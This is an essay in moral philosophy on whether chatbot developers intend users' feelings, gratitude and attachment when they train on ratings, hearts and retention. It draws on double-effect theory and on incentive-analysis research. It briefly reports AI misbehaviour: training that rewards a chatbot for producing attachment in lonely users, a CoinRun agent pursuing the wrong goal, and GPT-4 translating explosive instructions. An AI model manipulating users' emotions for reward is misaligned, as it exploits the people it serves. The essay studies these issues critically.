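*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that deals with contributions directly. It compares the action an agent chose with an alternative it rejected. If the alternative would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce a particular effect of the chosen action, the agent intended that effect.

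In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money without a fire, he would have no reason to light one, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to burn down the garage even if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed without a fire.

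The test also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to acquire beans. If the beans were guaranteed to be there, the robot could skip that step, so it intends to acquire them. This satisfies the requirement that anyone who intends a result also intends the steps necessary to reach it, which Ashton calls means-end consistency in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). Ashton adds that the law can treat an extremely likely side effect as intended in an "oblique" sense. Ward and colleagues leave this sense out, and so does the principle of double effect.

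The substitution test concerns whether the plan the developer actually adopted relied on the attachment to get approval. This is easy to confuse with whether the developer would have been happy to get the same approval without the attachment. Almost any developer could honestly say yes to that, but people often regret having to use a particular means. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children even though he would be happy for the enemy to surrender with them unharmed.

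Often one effect is not enough to explain a choice. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who donates to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter. They look for the smallest group of effects that would make keeping her money just as good if she got them without donating. The group contains all three benefits, so she intends them all. She doesn't intend the newsletter, because keeping her money would be just as good without it.

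The test depends on what the agent believes. In another of their examples, a man named Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, if users' attachment raised a chatbot's ratings but the developer believed that better answers had done so, attachment was not the developer's means, though the developer may still have been careless.

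### A warm model and a plain one

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the test. A developer has a plain version of its chatbot with 60% approval and a warm version with 70%. The warm version makes more mistakes, and the developer considers the extra mistakes as bad as losing 3 points of approval. The developer therefore values the warm version at 67 and the plain one at 60, and releases the warm one.

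Suppose the developer believes that 9 of the 10 extra points come through users' warm feelings and 1 comes from something else, such as clearer wording. A plain version guaranteed to produce the same feelings would score 69, more than the warm version's 67. The developer would then have no reason to prefer the warm version, so the feelings are a means.

If only 1 point comes through warm feelings, a plain version guaranteed to produce them would score 61. The developer would still prefer the warm version at 67. The other benefits, worth 9 points, are enough to explain that choice, so the feelings are a side effect.

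When the points divide evenly, guaranteeing only the feelings or only the other benefits brings the plain version to 65. It takes both to match the warm version. Like the woman who gives to charity, the developer intends both.

| Points gained through warm feelings | Plain version with the feelings guaranteed | Plain version with the other benefits guaranteed | Warm version | The feelings are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
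| 9 | 69 | 61 | 67 | a means |
| 5 | 65 | 65 | 67 | a means, along with the other benefits |
| 1 | 61 | 69 | 67 | a side effect |

With these numbers, the feelings are a side effect if they contribute 3 points or fewer. If they contribute more than 3, they are part of the developer's reasons, and at 7 or more they are reason enough by themselves.

The lower limit equals the points lost to the extra mistakes, so if the warm version made none, even a single point gained through feelings would count as intended. The warm version would then be worth 70, and the other 9 points would bring the plain version only to 69. Counting that single point as intended seems too strict, since the developer would have released the warm version without it. So it is better to state how much the feelings contributed than to rely on the label "intended" alone.

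Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition Ward and colleagues build on, give an example in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). A man called Daniel chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics. When they compare his choice with doing nothing, their definition implies that he intends to support both, which is intuitively right. But when they compare it with another available programme, the definition implies that he intends to support only the schools.

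The same thing can happen with chatbots. Suppose warm feelings contribute 3 points. Compared with the plain version, they are a side effect, because guaranteeing them brings the plain version only to 63. But suppose the developer also had a third version with clearer explanations, no extra warmth and no extra mistakes, which earned 65% approval. Guaranteeing the feelings would bring that version to 68, above the chosen version's 67, so the developer passed it over because of the feelings.

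The fairest comparison for a real release is therefore with the other versions the developer seriously considered. OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users before the April 2025 update, so we could learn a lot from the rejected ones about why it chose the one it released. If the company had only one serious candidate, the natural comparison is with keeping the existing model.

### When retention decides the release

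An emotion can become a means even if the chatbot stays the same. In the earlier case, warm feelings contribute only 1 point and are a side effect. Some users will also become attached over the following weeks. If this happens too late to affect the ratings, the attachment plays no part in the decision, so it is a side effect too.

Now suppose the company adds a rule that it will replace the plain version, which is already in use, only if the share of users who come back after a month rises by at least 5 percentage points. In a long trial, the warm version raises this share by 8 points. The company believes that 6 of those points come from attachment and 2 from better answers. Without the attachment, the warm version would miss the threshold and the company would not release it.

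The substitution test gives the same result but takes an extra step. A plain version guaranteed to produce only the attachment would pass the retention check but score 60 against 67. One guaranteed to have only the clearer wording and other benefits would score 69 but fail the check. The plain version needs both to match the warm version, so the developer now intends the attachment along with those benefits. The warm feelings that affected the first ratings are still a side effect, because the developer could do without that 1 point.

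Real chatbots may well follow this pattern, since sadness at parting grew over the month in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. A retention check could detect an emotion that develops too late to show up in early ratings.

The argument works only if the company believes that attachment brings people back. Both Meta and OpenAI have described return visits as a sign that people find their products useful. If a company sincerely believes that usefulness explains the whole rise in return visits, attachment is not a means in its plan. That belief is harder to hold sincerely once the company's own researchers have found many attached users among the people who return most. A case in which training produces a means that nobody at the company specified is even harder to classify.

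### Incentives that run through feelings

A causal diagram can help a developer check whether training could reward a chatbot for producing an emotion. The diagram starts with the chatbot's reply and has an arrow from each cause to its effects. If a reply changes a user's feelings and those feelings change the rating, the diagram contains a path from the reply through the feelings to the reward.

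A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it could help the system score better. The test is whether the system's score would change if its decision could affect that thing separately from everything else. The system can have this incentive over users' feelings only if a causal diagram contains a path from its decision through those feelings to its score. Ratings from users create this path, but ratings from paid annotators mostly don't, because the annotator is not the person who may become attached. A retention target adds another path, because attached users return.

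Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an effect only if the diagram of its decision contains such a path, so the absence of a path rules out intent. They also prove that for any diagram with the path, some numbers would make the effect intended. Other numbers might not, so the path alone does not establish intent. In the example above, the path exists whether warm feelings contribute 9 points or 1.

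In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train systems without this incentive. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples include people's political beliefs, and a user's feelings towards a chatbot seem to qualify too. It is hard to specify how fond of a chatbot someone should be, and a system trying to increase fondness could easily exploit lonely people.

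A reply *a* earns reward R(a, F) when the user's feelings are F. Ordinary training favours the reply with the highest R(a, F(a)), where F(a) denotes the feelings the reply itself produces. A path-specific objective instead uses R(a, F(d)), where F(d) denotes the feelings a default reply *d* would have produced. This objective rewards the system for being clear or accurate, but not for changing the user's feelings.

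The worked example can use the plain version as the default. If 9 of the warm version's 10 extra points come through warm feelings, it keeps only 1 of them and still loses 3 for its mistakes. It scores 58 against the plain version's 60, so training would favour the plain version. If only 1 point comes through feelings, the warm version scores 66 and training would still favour it. Users would then get the warm feelings as a side effect.

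Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because the researchers calculate its reward as if the person were still on the path. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way too. It can respond to changes in the delicate part of the situation but has no incentive to cause them.

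They then tried the method on a simulated system that recommended articles to ten types of users. They assumed that users became more interested in the topics the system showed them. Ordinary training shifted users' preferences over time, and the path-specific objective slowed the shift with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

Removing the incentive did not stop people's preferences from shifting. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the topics they already liked. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the side effects are unlikely to be bad, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think stability might be a reasonable assumption for political preferences, which already withstand influence from many directions. It is less plausible for a lonely person's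 feelings towards a chatbot that is always available and kind, because the person could become attached even if nobody had rewarded the chatbot for causing attachment.

The path-specific reward is also hard to measure. To calculate it, a developer has to know how a user would have rated the warm replies while having the feelings that plain replies would have produced. No real user is ever in that position. Farquhar and colleagues say that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify these effects without further assumptions, though simulations can. Attachment develops over many conversations, and feelings are hard to observe. A developer could randomly vary a chatbot's warmth and ask people how they feel, but people in a good mood may both feel closer to the chatbot and rate it more highly. Separating the effect of closeness on ratings from the effect of mood would require assumptions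 that the experiment could not check.

Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their experiment, they protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty, because they thought a company may fairly build loyalty by providing good service. That is reasonable for a website that recommends articles. With a chatbot, loyalty may be hard to separate from attachment, so a developer who copied this choice would also leave attachment, the emotion in dispute, unprotected.

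### The objective, the model and the developer

An incentive in the training objective doesn't show that the developer wanted the emotion or that the chatbot wants it. Evidence about one of these three can be misleading about the others.

An agent trained on the video game CoinRun shows that a system can pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Its designers wanted it to collect a coin and rewarded it for doing so, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin, because guaranteeing it the coin did not change what it did.

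Ward and colleagues apply the same behavioural test to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. On this test, the model's first reply was intended to get the user to seek help.

But the test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Naming the explosive probably alerted the model to what the text was about, or led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. Taken at face value, though, the test would imply that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. When it is this uncertain what a model intends, it would be unwise to infer the intentions of the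 people who built it.

A developer can also dislike something that its objective rewards. Meta's training on heart reactions rewarded farewells, and the team regarded the extra farewells as a fault. So an objective that rewards attachment does not by itself show that the developer intends attachment. The developer must also have believed that attachment would raise the score, and have chosen or kept the objective at least partly for that reason. If it believed this but some other reason was enough to explain its choice, it only foresaw the attachment.

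Records of a company's decisions may support this premise. In *Intention and Genocide*, Kamm (2025) considers how to prove that a state intended to destroy an ethnic group when its attacks also served a military purpose. She suggests looking for a series of decisions in which the state passed over attacks that would spare the group and chose others that would help destroy it but were no more effective militarily. The developer's case is far less serious, but the same method applies. If a company repeatedly chose between versions that were equally accurate, safe and well liked, and each time picked the one that left users more attached, approval could not explain the pattern.

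Kamm also points out that the records may include reasons that did not decide the matter. A memo might list weak attachment as a drawback of a version that the company released anyway for its accuracy. That would be evidence that the company wanted attachment, but not that it released this version for that reason.

### Whether ratings are only a measure of quality

Many developers would say that their goal is to produce good answers, and that they use ratings only because ratings are the most convenient way to measure quality. On this view, they don't intend users' warm feelings, which are a source of error in the measurement.

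This can be a good defence. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature wants the fever to come down. If she learns that the reading fell because the thermometer was next to an ice pack, she isn't pleased, and she takes the temperature again. A developer that cares only about quality should react the same way if it learns that ratings rose because users had grown fond of the chatbot. It should discount that part of the rise or find raters whose feelings are not involved.

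If the developer in the worked example knows that 9 of the 10 points come through warm feelings and treats them as error, the warm version is worth 58 and the plain one 60, so the developer should not release the warm version. If the developer releases it anyway, the defence fails, because the decision makes sense only if the developer valued the extra approval wherever it came from. If only 1 point comes through feelings, the warm version is worth 66 even after the correction, and releasing it is consistent with the defence.

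A developer that never estimated how much of the score comes from users' fondness may still be sincere in treating ratings as a measure. But it cannot rely on the comparison with a thermometer for long, because taking a patient's temperature does not change it, whereas training on ratings makes highly rated replies more common, whatever made people rate them highly. If fondness raises ratings at all, training may increase its share of the score. The developer therefore has more reason than a doctor to keep checking what it is measuring.

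By this standard, Meta's team does fairly well on the farewells, which it considered a fault even though they earned hearts. The defence looks weaker for the early versions of GPT-4o, if engineers really kept training on user preferences because people liked the model, even though it had improved little at science or reasoning. They may have had other kinds of quality in mind, such as tone, but then they need to say what the ratings were measuring.

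Some developers would reply that how people feel is part of quality. Meta's team included "delight" in its true objective, and a chatbot that leaves people feeling better may well be a better product. This view is reasonable, but a developer that counts users' warm feelings as part of what makes an answer good intends those feelings, so it can no longer call them a side effect. It then has to argue that they are good for users. That is easier to argue for momentary comfort than for attachment, and a developer can intend the comfort without intending the attachment.

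### Acting because an effect will occur

In some cases a developer would not have released a chatbot if it hadn't expected users to feel certain emotions, yet it seems wrong to say that the developer was trying to produce those emotions. Kamm gives an example, which Liao discusses at length. Some people want to throw a party to have fun. They know the party will leave a big mess, and they wouldn't hold it if they had to clean up alone. But they expect their friends to feel indebted and help. According to Kamm, they throw the party *because* their friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

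Indebtedness is close to gratitude, so the example suits chatbots rather well. Suppose a developer wants to release a more accurate but slower model. The developer worries that impatient users will leave, but expects them to put up with the delay because they are grateful for earlier help. It would not release the model without that gratitude. The developer's aim is still accuracy, and the gratitude removes an obstacle to releasing the model.

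Kamm uses such cases against a popular way of identifying intentions, the Counterfactual Test. On this test, an agent intended an effect if they would have had any reason to act differently were the effect not going to occur. The hosts would have called off the party if their friends were not going to feel indebted, so the test implies, mistakenly in Kamm's view, that they intended the indebtedness.

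The substitution test gives the same answer as Kamm in the party case. The hosts would have no reason to hold a party if they were guaranteed just as much fun without one. Having indebted friends without a party would gain them nothing, since there would be no mess to clean up, so the fun alone explains their choice.

The Counterfactual Test is also stricter than the substitution test when an emotion contributes only a little to approval. If warm feelings account for 1 point of approval, losing them would give the developer at least a slight reason to look for another version. The feelings would then be intended under the Counterfactual Test, although they are a side effect under the substitution test. The Counterfactual Test seems more useful for finding out what a developer welcomed, and the substitution test for finding out what decided the release.

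In *Intention and Genocide*, Kamm adds a further question to separate acting "because of" an effect from acting "in order to" produce it. She imagines an attack on a military facility that will also kill civilians. The attackers would call it off if the civilians were going to survive, because only grief over the deaths will keep the community from quickly rebuilding the facility. Suppose they bomb the facility and the civilians survive. Kamm asks whether the attackers would do anything more to kill them if it were easy, risk-free and undetectable. If not, she says, they did not intend the deaths.

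We may need to ask the same question about the retention rule in the worked example. A company might use retention as a safeguard, to check that a better model does not drive people away. If users fail to become attached and the return rate drops, it will withdraw the version or try to find out what is wrong with it. A company that intends attachment will instead look for ways to create it, such as a warmer greeting or more reminders of past conversations. Both companies refuse to release a version that fails the check, so we can tell them apart only by what they do next.

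Kamm's question is easier to answer about software than about bombing, because developers revise their products all the time. After the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users, Sam Altman called for better use of user signals. This looks like a further step to produce an effect that was missing, which suggests that OpenAI intended users to feel some connection with the chatbot. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI intended attachment, since people can feel a connection with something without being distressed when they lose it.

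Liao doubts that the distinction matters much morally, even where it is clear. The man who passed the nuts would not have done anything more to kill his enemy, but he still intended the death. The party's hosts also seem to be manipulating their friends, whatever their main reason for holding it. They rely on their friends' sense of obligation to make the plan work, when asking for help would have been more respectful. Kamm replies that the guests only clean up a mess they made themselves. Liao answers that friends do not just try to break even with one another.

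Liao's complaint may apply with more force to a chatbot than to a party host, even though users are not a company's friends and expect it to pursue its own interests. Guests know who their hosts are and what a party involves, whereas a user who puts up with a slow answer out of gratitude may believe that the chatbot helped because it cared. If the developer is counting on that belief, it is taking advantage of the user's mistake, even if it would never have done anything extra to encourage the belief. A developer that told users the new model was slower but more accurate would let them decide whether the wait was worth it.

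## Whether approval can be sought without seeking the emotion

A developer that trains a chatbot on user approval can admit that users' feelings produce much of that approval and still deny that it sought the feelings. It may say that it wanted the click and that the feeling merely came with it.

This reply is better than it sounds, because Meta's training counted each logged heart the same, whether the user tapped it out of habit or in tears. If users had tapped the same hearts while feeling nothing, the reward model would have learned the same scores and the team would have measured the same gain. The plan depends on the taps, and what users feel while tapping doesn't seem to be part of it.

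The substitution test does not answer this, because it treats a user's feelings as one effect and measures how much they contributed. The developer wants to split that effect into a readiness to tap, which it needed, and an emotion, which it did not. This kind of reply is familiar to philosophers. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes how an apparently intended bad effect can turn out to be an intended neutral effect, in this case the tap, that is closely connected to a foreseen bad one.

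### Seeming dead and seeming pleased

The best-known example comes from Jonathan Bennett's 1980 lectures, *Morality and Consequences*. Bennett held that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. So he asks both bombers whether they would have been less likely to fly the raid if they had believed that no civilians would die and had worked out what would follow. The terror bomber says yes, because enemy morale would hold, but the tactical bomber says no, because the factory would still be in ruins.

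But the terror bomber only needs the civilians' bodies to lie still long enough for the enemy to believe they are dead and surrender. If they all got up afterwards, his plan would still have worked. By the same test, he intends them to seem dead and merely foresees that they will be dead. Bennett thought this absurd, but he could find no principled way to avoid it. He concluded that the idea of intending something as a means has no place in basic moral thinking, or at least not in his.

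The developer's reply has the same structure. The developer's records can show only that users seem pleased, and pleasing millions of people is the easiest way to make them seem pleased.

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gives a different example. A fat man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, trapping a party of explorers inside as floodwater rises. Suppose they blow him up with a stick of dynamite and then explain that they never wanted to kill him, only "to blow him into small pieces". Foot uses the story to show that the principle of double effect would be ridiculous if it accepted that excuse.

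The bomber makes people seem dead by killing them, so the death comes first and the appearance follows. For the explorers, the explosion and the man's death are more or less one event, so they don't blow him up by killing him. A chatbot developer resembles the bomber if pleasure makes a user tap the button, and the explorers if approving of an answer simply is being pleased with it.

### How the developer gets the click

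William Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, thinks the bomber's excuse rests mostly on a confusion. The bomber plans to make the civilians seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are a means to that appearance, one step earlier in the same causal chain. He would be just as happy if by some miracle the bombs only stunned everyone, but that makes no difference, as with any regretted means.

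The same question applies to developers. A company that moved the heart button to a spot where people often touch the screen by accident would collect more hearts without pleasing anyone, and it could truthfully say that it was seeking only clicks. But a company that trains its chatbot to be warmer gets its extra hearts from people who like the warmth, and it has no other way of getting them.

The bomber can reply that he meant only to hit the civilians hard enough to make them look dead, not to kill them. Fitzpatrick admits that this reply is harder to dismiss. The developer can similarly say that it meant only to put users into whatever state makes them tap.

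For simple pleasure, this reply seems weaker than the bomber's. The bomber has no use for the permanence of the civilians' deaths, but in many cases pleasure is the very state that makes a user tap, so it has no comparable extra part. Gratitude and attachment, however, include more than the plan needs. Someone who is grateful in the full sense believes that the chatbot has goodwill towards her, and someone who is attached to it will be distressed to lose it. The developer may have had no use for that belief or distress, and most of the disagreement between philosophers is about extra parts like these.

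Bennett also reports a suggestion by Gilbert Harman that limits who can use the reply. If a man expects his action to have two effects but has never distinguished them, it seems wrong to say that he intended one and not the other, even if he would have settled for one. A product team that has always talked about hearts as proof that people love the chatbot may never have distinguished the click from the feeling, in which case it didn't seek the click rather than the feeling. But Bennett points out that the distinction is easy to acquire. Someone only has to raise the question once, so the reply might be unavailable for one release and available for the next.

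### When two effects are too close to separate

Foot answers by discussing an operation in which a surgeon crushes an unborn child's skull to save the mother. She says the crushing and the child's death are "much too close" for the principle to treat one as intended and the other as merely foreseen, and she tells the cave story to show how odd it would be to separate such effects. Most people would surely agree, but she immediately asks what the criterion of closeness is, and sets the difficulty aside. Bennett complains that nobody has explained what "too close" means here, or why that kind of closeness should matter morally.

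Fitzpatrick tries to supply the criterion. He says two effects are too close when one constitutes the other and does not merely cause it. Suppose a driver steers a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The turn causes the death, but they are separate events in separate places, so she can intend the turn without intending the death, even if she is certain the death will follow. By contrast, when the man in the cave explodes, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed, so anyone who knows this and aims at the explosion also aims at the death.

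Fitzpatrick adds two qualifications that matter for chatbots. The first concerns later effects. If someone cuts an attacker on Monday to get away, foreseeing that he will bleed to death on Tuesday, the death is a distinct event and she need not intend it. The second concerns conventions. If a university rule makes students with an F ineligible for financial aid, a teacher who knows the rule and gives a deserved F seems not to intend the student's loss of aid, although under the rule having an F constitutes being ineligible. Fitzpatrick suggests this is because the teacher can attribute the connection to someone else, who made the rule and enforces it, whereas no one else is responsible for the connection between exploding and dying.

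He doesn't define constitution exactly, and he accepts that in some cases between the explosion and the knife cut, nobody can say whether the death is a separate event. He doesn't think this matters much, since dusk does not prevent us from telling day from night. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, raises a more serious objection to appeals to closeness in general. Suppose your only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at him from close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that you can intend only to stop him, and McMahan finds this plausible. But burning him to death is about as close to stopping him as exploding is to dying, so if closeness implies that the explorers intend a death, it may imply that you do too.

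### Counting only what the plan needs

The strict view of intention avoids that result by holding that an agent intends only what the plan needs, however closely other effects are tied to it. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) sets out one version, adapted from Bennett, in which people intend the expected consequences that explain why they act and merely foresee the rest. This fits how people plan, and it doesn't require a theory of how close an effect must be to what is intended to count as intended too.

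The problem with the strict view is that almost no one counts as intending harm under it. In a variant of the trolley case, someone pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley before it hits five people. The pusher needs the man's body to be in the way, but he does not need the man to be hurt and would be delighted to see him climb down uninjured. On the strict view, he only foresees the harm. McMahan observes that plans very rarely require, in the strictest sense, that a person be harmed. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the example of a hired killer instructed to sneak into a zoo and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. Charged with murder, the killer argues that he intended to kill a mammal, and that it was irrelevant to him that the mammal was human.

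Some philosophers respond that intentions are not as flexible as this. Elizabeth Anscombe ridiculed the idea that someone could say he was merely moving a knife through a region of space when there was a neck in it. She wrote that circumstances, and the facts about the means a person chooses, "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". *What have I done?* (Chappell 2013), which quotes her, argues that intentions are normally visible in what people do, and that the agent is not always the best judge of them. Chappell gives the example of a man who has told himself every evening for 25 years that he'll just put his head round the door of the bar to ask whether a friend has been in, and has stayed until closing every time. A company that says after each release that users' fondness was incidental may eventually be in a similar position.

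Joshua Stuchlik also uses an Anscombe-style account of intentional action in *The Closeness Problem*, a chapter of his book *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021). He argues that critics have exaggerated the closeness problem and that the principle of double effect needs no separate criterion of closeness. If he is right, we can ask directly what the developer was doing when it trained for hearts, and the answer will usually be that it was trying to make people like the chatbot.

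The chief objection is that accounts like Anscombe's are often thought to make the problem worse, because they allow an action to be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The bomber relies on this distinction to deny intending the harm. Chappell would block that defence by appealing to our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing. This works well for firing a gun at someone's head, but training a language model on heart reactions is much newer, and people may not yet share an understanding of what it counts as doing.

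### Using people without wanting them harmed

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn objects to any choice in which the agent means to affect someone for a purpose and that person is harmed as a result, whether or not the agent intends the harm. He calls this direct agency. The terror bomber may insist that he wants the civilians only to look dead, but he certainly means his bombs to hit them, and he means this to serve his purpose. Quinn finds it offensive to presume that the victims are available for the bomber's purposes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he doesn't regard direct agency as always wrong, but it needs a greater benefit to justify it than the same harm would need if it came about indirectly.

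The harm has to come from the involvement itself. Bennett objected that Quinn would have to condemn a quarantine, because it deliberately involves sick people in a plan and they then die. Fitzpatrick answers that the disease, not the isolation, kills them. The same may be true of many unhappy chatbot users. If a man was lonely before he opened the app and is still lonely after using it for a month, the company has used his visits, but they did not cause his loneliness.

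Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) argue in *Quinn on Double Effect* that Quinn's definition includes people it shouldn't. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library but would feel awkward with Sam sitting there, so he makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack fits Quinn's definition because he deliberately got Sam out of the library, this served his purpose, and Sam died as a result. But Jack only told a small lie, which is hardly comparable to terror bombing.

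Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that was useful. Sam's being out of the library was useful to Jack, but it did not kill Sam. Fischer and colleagues argue that this narrower reading no longer covers the terror bomber either, because he only needed the civilians to seem dead, and seeming dead did not harm them. For his account to cover the bomber but not Jack, Quinn has to say how closely the useful part must be connected to the harm, which is the question he was trying to avoid.

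A court that summons someone for jury duty uses her for its purposes and restricts her liberty. To avoid condemning such things, Quinn says that direct agency makes an action worse only if the action would violate someone's right anyway. McMahan also objects to this condition. He imagines a man who hopes to inherit from his rich uncle and asks him to go out in a storm and close the car windows, because there is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. Asking your uncle to close some windows violates no right, so Quinn's version does not condemn the request, even though it is a clear example of what the principle should condemn.

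### Why no answer has won

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged. It cites Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless's 2015 survey of the proposals, *So Close, Yet So Far*, which, according to its subtitle, explains why the solutions fall short. Nelkin and Rickless also doubt that there is a good reason for the original rule against aiming at evil. If "evil" means something wrong, the rule is circular. If it only means something bad for somebody, aiming at it doesn't seem wrong in itself, as the dentist's probing shows. Stuchlik replied to them in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017), but the dispute has continued. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, a more recent survey, argues that the strongest version of the objection may be a dilemma, and that nobody has solved it.

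The problem is partly that philosophers test every account on the same few cases, and an account loose enough to condemn the terror bomber tends also to condemn the woman with the flame-thrower, whom it should excuse. Simon Fitzpatrick finds that a version of Quinn's distinction best matches how ordinary people judge trolley cases. His finding does not show which account is correct, though it may help predict how the public will judge a company.

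Someone judging a particular chatbot can't wait until the dispute between the accounts is settled, but may not need to if the accounts agree about that chatbot. The table below shows what each account implies about the developer's reply for three pairs of an emotion and a signal. In all three, the developer expected the emotion to produce the signal and acted partly for that reason. Otherwise, the emotion would normally be a side effect and the reply would be true.

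| Account | Pleasure and a thumbs-up | Gratitude and a heart | Attachment and returning next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot's closeness | Reply fails | Unclear | Probably fails for the bond, succeeds for later grief |
| Fitzpatrick's constitution | Reply fails | Fails, even for the belief that the chatbot cares | Fails for the bond, succeeds for later grief |
| Strict view | Reply fails | Succeeds for that belief, unless the plan relied on it | Fails for the pull to return, succeeds for later grief |
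| Anscombe's approach, as in Stuchlik and Chappell | Reply fails | Depends on what the replies invited users to believe | Depends on what the company knew was bringing people back |
| Quinn's direct agency | Makes no difference, as pleasure rarely harms | Fails if the gratitude harms the user | Fails, even for later grief |

These are applications of the accounts, since none of the philosophers wrote about chatbots, and some of the entries are open to argument.

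### Pleasure and a thumbs-up

People can approve of an answer without enjoying it. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous may give a thumbs-up to a frightening reply because it was clear and told her to see a doctor. Her approval is a judgment that the answer was good. With a joke or a kind word, it is hard to separate that judgment from the enjoyment, and approving does seem to consist partly in being pleased.

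The developer can describe what it wanted in two ways, and both imply that it intended users to be pleased. If it wanted people really to like the jokes, it wanted them to be pleased, because liking a joke amounts to being pleased by it. If it wanted only the recorded tap, the pleasure is a separate event that produces the tap, and the obvious answer to Fitzpatrick's question about how the developer planned to get the tap is by pleasing people. Even on the strict view, the developer intended the pleasure, since this plan needs the pleasure itself.

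A developer can seek approval without seeking the emotion when users approve for some other reason. If it trains a tax assistant on thumbs-up ratings and has good reason to think people give them for correct answers, it can say that any pleasure was incidental. Meta's team could not say this so easily about heart reactions, because it thought the reward model trained on them was probably useful only for tone and style.

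It matters little if the developer loses this argument, because pleasing people is usually not wrong. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, criticizes one common explanation of the principle because it implausibly implies that *benefiting* people as a means is wrong. A café does nothing wrong by making good coffee so that customers will come back. Quinn's version avoids this problem by restricting the objection to cases where using people harms them. If the pleasure comes from flattery that leads a user into a reckless decision, the company has used her in a way that harmed her.

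### Gratitude and a heart

A user may tap a heart to express gratitude, or she may tap it because a recipe worked and also feel grateful. Gratitude explains the tap only in the first case. In the second, the developer would have received the heart even if she hadn't felt grateful. The log looks the same either way, but the mix of factual and friendly replies that received hearts at Meta suggests that both happen.

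By convention, giving a heart is an act of thanking or liking, and people often thank one another without feeling grateful, so seeking hearts is not automatically seeking gratitude. This doesn't show that the developer is blameless. The teacher who gives an F can blame the university for the rule about financial aid, but the developer decides which reactions its app offers and which of them to train on. Although it did not invent the meaning of a heart, it could have offered a button marked "correct" instead.

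When hearts do express gratitude, the accounts disagree about whether the developer intends the user's belief that the chatbot cares about her. On Fitzpatrick's account, a developer who intends the gratitude seems to intend this belief too, because without it the user would only be glad. On the strict view, the developer only foresees any false belief she forms about the chatbot's goodwill, because the plan requires only a warm impulse that leads her to tap the heart.

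That defence depends on what the developer thought was producing the hearts. One of the replies that scored well with Meta's reward model told the user to "know you're loved". If a team concluded that such lines earn hearts because people believe them, and kept them for that reason, its plan would depend on their belief, and even on the strict view, the belief would be intended. Meta's published account doesn't show that its team concluded this. On Anscombe's approach, we might not need to know, since a profession of love invites belief whatever the team thinks it is doing. But nobody at Meta wrote the line, which makes it harder to say what anyone there was doing with it.

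### Attachment and returning next week

Attachment takes time to form, so much depends on when the developer measures retention. A new user who comes back in her second week is probably curious, or found the chatbot useful. If she becomes attached over months of visits, the attachment results from her returning, which is the effect the developer wanted, so it is a side effect on every account, including Quinn's. A user of six months may return *because* she is attached, and a developer that counts on this is using the attachment as a means. A single retention figure can include both kinds of user. Meta's team measured retention in users' second week, when most of any attachment had probably not yet formed.

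Suppose the developer does count on attachment. Bennett has an example that fits this case better than the bomber does. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. He is sure the union will never recover, but he needs it out of action for only a month and would do the same if it were going to flourish again from January. Bennett thinks it natural to say that he intends the month of disunity and merely foresees the rest. Likewise, a developer with a target for next week's visits needs people to feel drawn back only until next week. It doesn't need a bond that lasts for years and ends in grief when the company retires the model.

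Fitzpatrick would not divide the bond so finely. Seeking the chatbot's company is part of attachment, so a developer that aims at a lasting pull towards the chatbot, and knows what such a pull is, arguably aims at attachment. But he accepts Bennett's verdict on the union, and the grief, like the death on Tuesday, is a distinct event, which may be a year away. His account and the strict view therefore agree that the developer can foresee the grief without intending it.

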